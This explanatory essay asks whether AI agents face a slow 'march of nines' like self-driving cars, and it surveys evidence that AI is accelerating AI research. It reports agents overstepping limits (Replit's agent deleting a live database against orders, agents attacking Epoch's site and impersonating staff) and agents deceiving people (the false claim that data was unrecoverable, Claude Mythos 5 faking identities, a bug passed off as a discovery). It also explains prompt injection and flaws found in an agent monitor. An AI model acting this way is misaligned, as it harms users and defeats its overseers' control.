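In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he later did. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

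The agent had disobeyed a clear instruction, which is a failure of reliability, and Replit had given it the power to delete live data. The company could fix the second problem within days, and doing so made the first much less dangerous.

The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent began moving the files as if it had worked. Windows instead gave each file the folder's name, so each one overwrote the last. This was purely a failure of reliability, since a competent person would have checked for the folder first, and stricter permissions would hardly have helped when the job was to move files.

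People can also disagree about which kind of failure has occurred. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after the company's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon called it a user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts may be right, since either narrower permissions or a more careful agent would have prevented the damage.

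In a more recent case, agents went beyond their task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026, when agents in another organization's safety evaluation tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. They did not access private data, but a more capable agent might have. Making agents better at completing tasks wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

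## Do language-model agents face the same barrier as self-driving cars?

Many people who expect agents to change the world slowly base that view on self-driving cars, as Karpathy does with his "march of nines". The full argument has four premises:

1. Long delays have followed impressive AI demonstrations.
2. Rare cases caused much of the delay.
3. Agents meet rare cases too.
4. The uses that matter need high reliability.

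If all of these claims are true, agents will probably take many years to go from good demonstrations to large effects. The claims about the past fit self-driving cars well but other products less well. Agents clearly meet rare cases, though they can cope with them in ways a car can't. The claim that important uses need high reliability is the weakest, because agents that often fail can still be useful for AI research and some kinds of crime.

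### How well does the history fit?

People waited decades for dependable speech recognition, translation, robots and self-driving cars after seeing good demonstrations. But people tend to remember the technologies that disappointed them, and others arrived quickly. Coding assistants took about a year. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific contest in late 2020, and by the following summer biologists could look up its predictions in a free database.

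The length of a delay also depends on which demonstration we count from. Driverless taxis reached the public 25 years after the long drives of 1995, but only about six years after the ride that made Karpathy think the product was close. Cars had improved greatly between the two demonstrations. If takeovers came at random, Dickmanns's 1995 car would have completed a six-mile trip without help about a third of the time, and Google's 2016 test cars would have done so about 99.9% of the time.

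Agents are closer to the 1995 car on unfamiliar freelance projects, where the best agent succeeds 41% of the time. They may be closer to the 2016 cars on the business tasks that GPT-6 Astra can repeat 20 times without a failure, although 20 runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 14%. The history of self-driving cars therefore supports very different forecasts for different kinds of work.

Rare cases explain only part of the delays. For decades, speech recognizers, translation programs and robots failed at ordinary requests because their methods were weak. Agents still fail in this way. Epoch AI gave them 11 tasks that its staff do, and would have rejected or sent back the work on all 11. Better models may fix such failures quickly, but the long tail of rare failures could then delay agents, as it did self-driving cars.

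Optimists reply that general training also helps with rare cases. Their best historical evidence is translation, where language models learned much of Bar-Hillel's "universal encyclopedia" of world knowledge without anyone listing the cases.

### Is an agent's job harder than a car's?

In some ways, the barrier is higher for language-model agents. A driverless taxi does one job on streets that its maker has mapped, and it can usually stop when it can't handle a situation. An office agent might reconcile accounts in the morning and answer a customer's legal threat in the afternoon. It can't undo some of its actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Liability is another obstacle. An accountant who signs a false tax return can lose her license, so she has good reason to check the figures herself, however good the agent's record is.

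Agents also face people who want them to fail. They read emails and web pages that anyone can write, so an attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. Suppose one message in a million would make an agent forward its owner's passwords. An agent that reads 100 messages a day would meet such a message by chance about once in 27 years, but an attacker who discovers the wording can send it to every user at once. Success rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave under attack.

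Language-model agents have some advantages over self-driving cars. People can reverse most digital mistakes if they have kept a backup. A program can fully check some kinds of work, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an agent that fails can often try again, whereas a car can't retry a left turn after a crash. A new model can improve at programming, bookkeeping and translation at once, while Waymo has to map each new city. The model's maker can deliver it to every customer within days, without building cars or depots.

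Delivering fixes quickly matters less than it seems. Waymo can also update its whole fleet, but its cars still drove into a construction zone after a recall meant to prevent that. The slow part was finding a repair that worked. Fast delivery also means that a bad update reaches everyone within days. Agent makers may have more trouble noticing a fault, because a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is much easier to miss than a crash.

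Checking and retrying help most on tasks where success is easy to recognize. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. So far, the comparison with cars seems to fit best when the work requires judgment or exposes the agent to strangers, and least when a program can check the result.

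### Would reliable agents still spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, expect slow change even if agents become very good. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organizations decide to use the products, and the benefits then have to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, which they describe as the median outcome without giving probabilities.

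In their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed. They want to know, for instance, what prevents companies from doing more drug testing by computer simulation.

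Waymo is fairly good evidence for this view. Its cars have injury crashes far less often than human drivers on city streets, yet they drive only about one in every 16,000 miles driven in America. But software is cheaper to copy than a car. The technology chief of one software company told its developers to double their output with AI, and they nearly did so in ten months. That is slow compared with the release of a new model, but it is much less than decades.

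A company that makes AI faces even fewer delays, because it can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access, without retraining customers or rebuilding another company's records. If slow organizations are the main barrier, we should expect that barrier to be lowest in AI research.

### How much can imperfect agents speed up AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but didn't try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main conclusion, which is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR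 wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

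The agents were far from fully reliable. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, which is less than one nine (90%). METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers directing Claude and reviewing the code it writes.

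Research can tolerate a lot of failure. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that colleagues now test far more ideas with AI's help, including some they would have skipped before because each took a day or two to set up. If an agent writes broken code for one experiment in four, the researcher still gets results from the other three. But the researcher has to recognize the broken one, which is harder if the agent presents a bug as a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch's test.

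METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause. Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR's estimate of AI's share is too high. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments as well. He uses a model in which

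software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment computing)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. AI's contribution alone would then make progress up to about 1.5 times as fast as before.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of this project, thinks a doubling would mean that AI is helping researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

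1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each contributed half of earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better methods require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, tripling the rate takes 3², or nine, times as much labor. Cotra's range for methods is two to three times, so her range for labor is four to nine.
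3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the formula. With Tadepalli's exponents, step 2 would give about seven instead of nine. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

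Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

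There are also reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. It took no payment for the work, and Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, it said in a private report that a higher figure was plausible, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

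The doubling is thus an informed judgment that outsiders can't verify, and it concerns progress on tasks with clear answers at one company. Google has reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research. But even half of METR's estimated effect would seriously weaken the argument from self-driving cars, because it would mean that agents well short of 90% reliability on hard tasks were already speeding up one of the most consequential uses of AI.

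### Why can one success be enough?

Some dangerous uses tolerate even more failure. Suppose an agent that tries to break into computer systems succeeds once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

An agent that often makes mistakes can still succeed once in ten attempts. If a break-in takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes them all about 11% of the time. Few companies would let such an agent work unsupervised, but a criminal could keep running it until it succeeded.

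It is then the defender who needs very high reliability. Keeping the chance of any break-in over 50 attempts below 5% requires stopping about 99.9% of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the agent always fails on half of the systems and succeeds 20% of the time on the others. Its average success rate is still 10%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen system have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker who doesn't care which system he breaks into can avoid this problem by trying 50 different ones. Defenders who notice the early attempts may be able to block the later ones.

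Repetition helps much less when each attempt is slow, expensive or hard to judge. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need weeks and scarce materials for each attempt, would risk arrest or infection, and might be unable to tell whether it had worked. For that kind of attack, the unreliability of AI help could be a real obstacle.

### What would a reliability barrier mean for AI risk?

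If reliability improves slowly, companies will probably take longer to replace workers. To replace an employee entirely, a system must also handle the awkward cases, and the Postal Service was still paying people to read difficult addresses after thirty years. Companies could still hire fewer people, as the Postal Service eventually did, because one person can handle the exceptions from many machines.

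The delay would also give regulators and researchers more warning, since they could study agents' failures before anyone trusted agents with vital systems. But they can study only the agents they can see, and AI companies use their newest models internally first. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

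Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate computing. Regular figures would make the warning much more useful, but they would need outside verification. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called off METR's planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety.

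A reliability barrier would give little protection against misuse that has to succeed only once, such as breaking into a computer system. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. For break-ins, resilience could mean backups, quick repairs and separate networks, which limit the damage when an attempt succeeds.

Slow progress would not prevent accidents either, because companies can deploy agents before they are ready, and an agent too unreliable to replace an office worker can still cause serious trouble. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

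Safeguards also have a long tail of rare failures, because a system that monitors agents has to catch rare kinds of misbehavior that its designers may not have imagined. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production system. If reliability takes a long time to achieve, so will dependable monitoring, and companies may be using powerful agents in the meantime.

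Automated research inside AI companies could weaken the barrier by producing better methods for making agents reliable. Cotra says that naively extrapolating the current acceleration would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

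The main disagreement is whether gains on tasks with clear answers will carry over to deciding which experiments are worth running. The evidence that they will is still weak, as agents' poor results on Epoch's research project suggest. But AI companies may not soon need agents to make these decisions, because their researchers can keep making them while agents do more of the other work.

Faster research wouldn't reveal rare failures any sooner. If a company replaces its models twice as often and the number of users stays the same, each model will have been used half as much by the time it is replaced.
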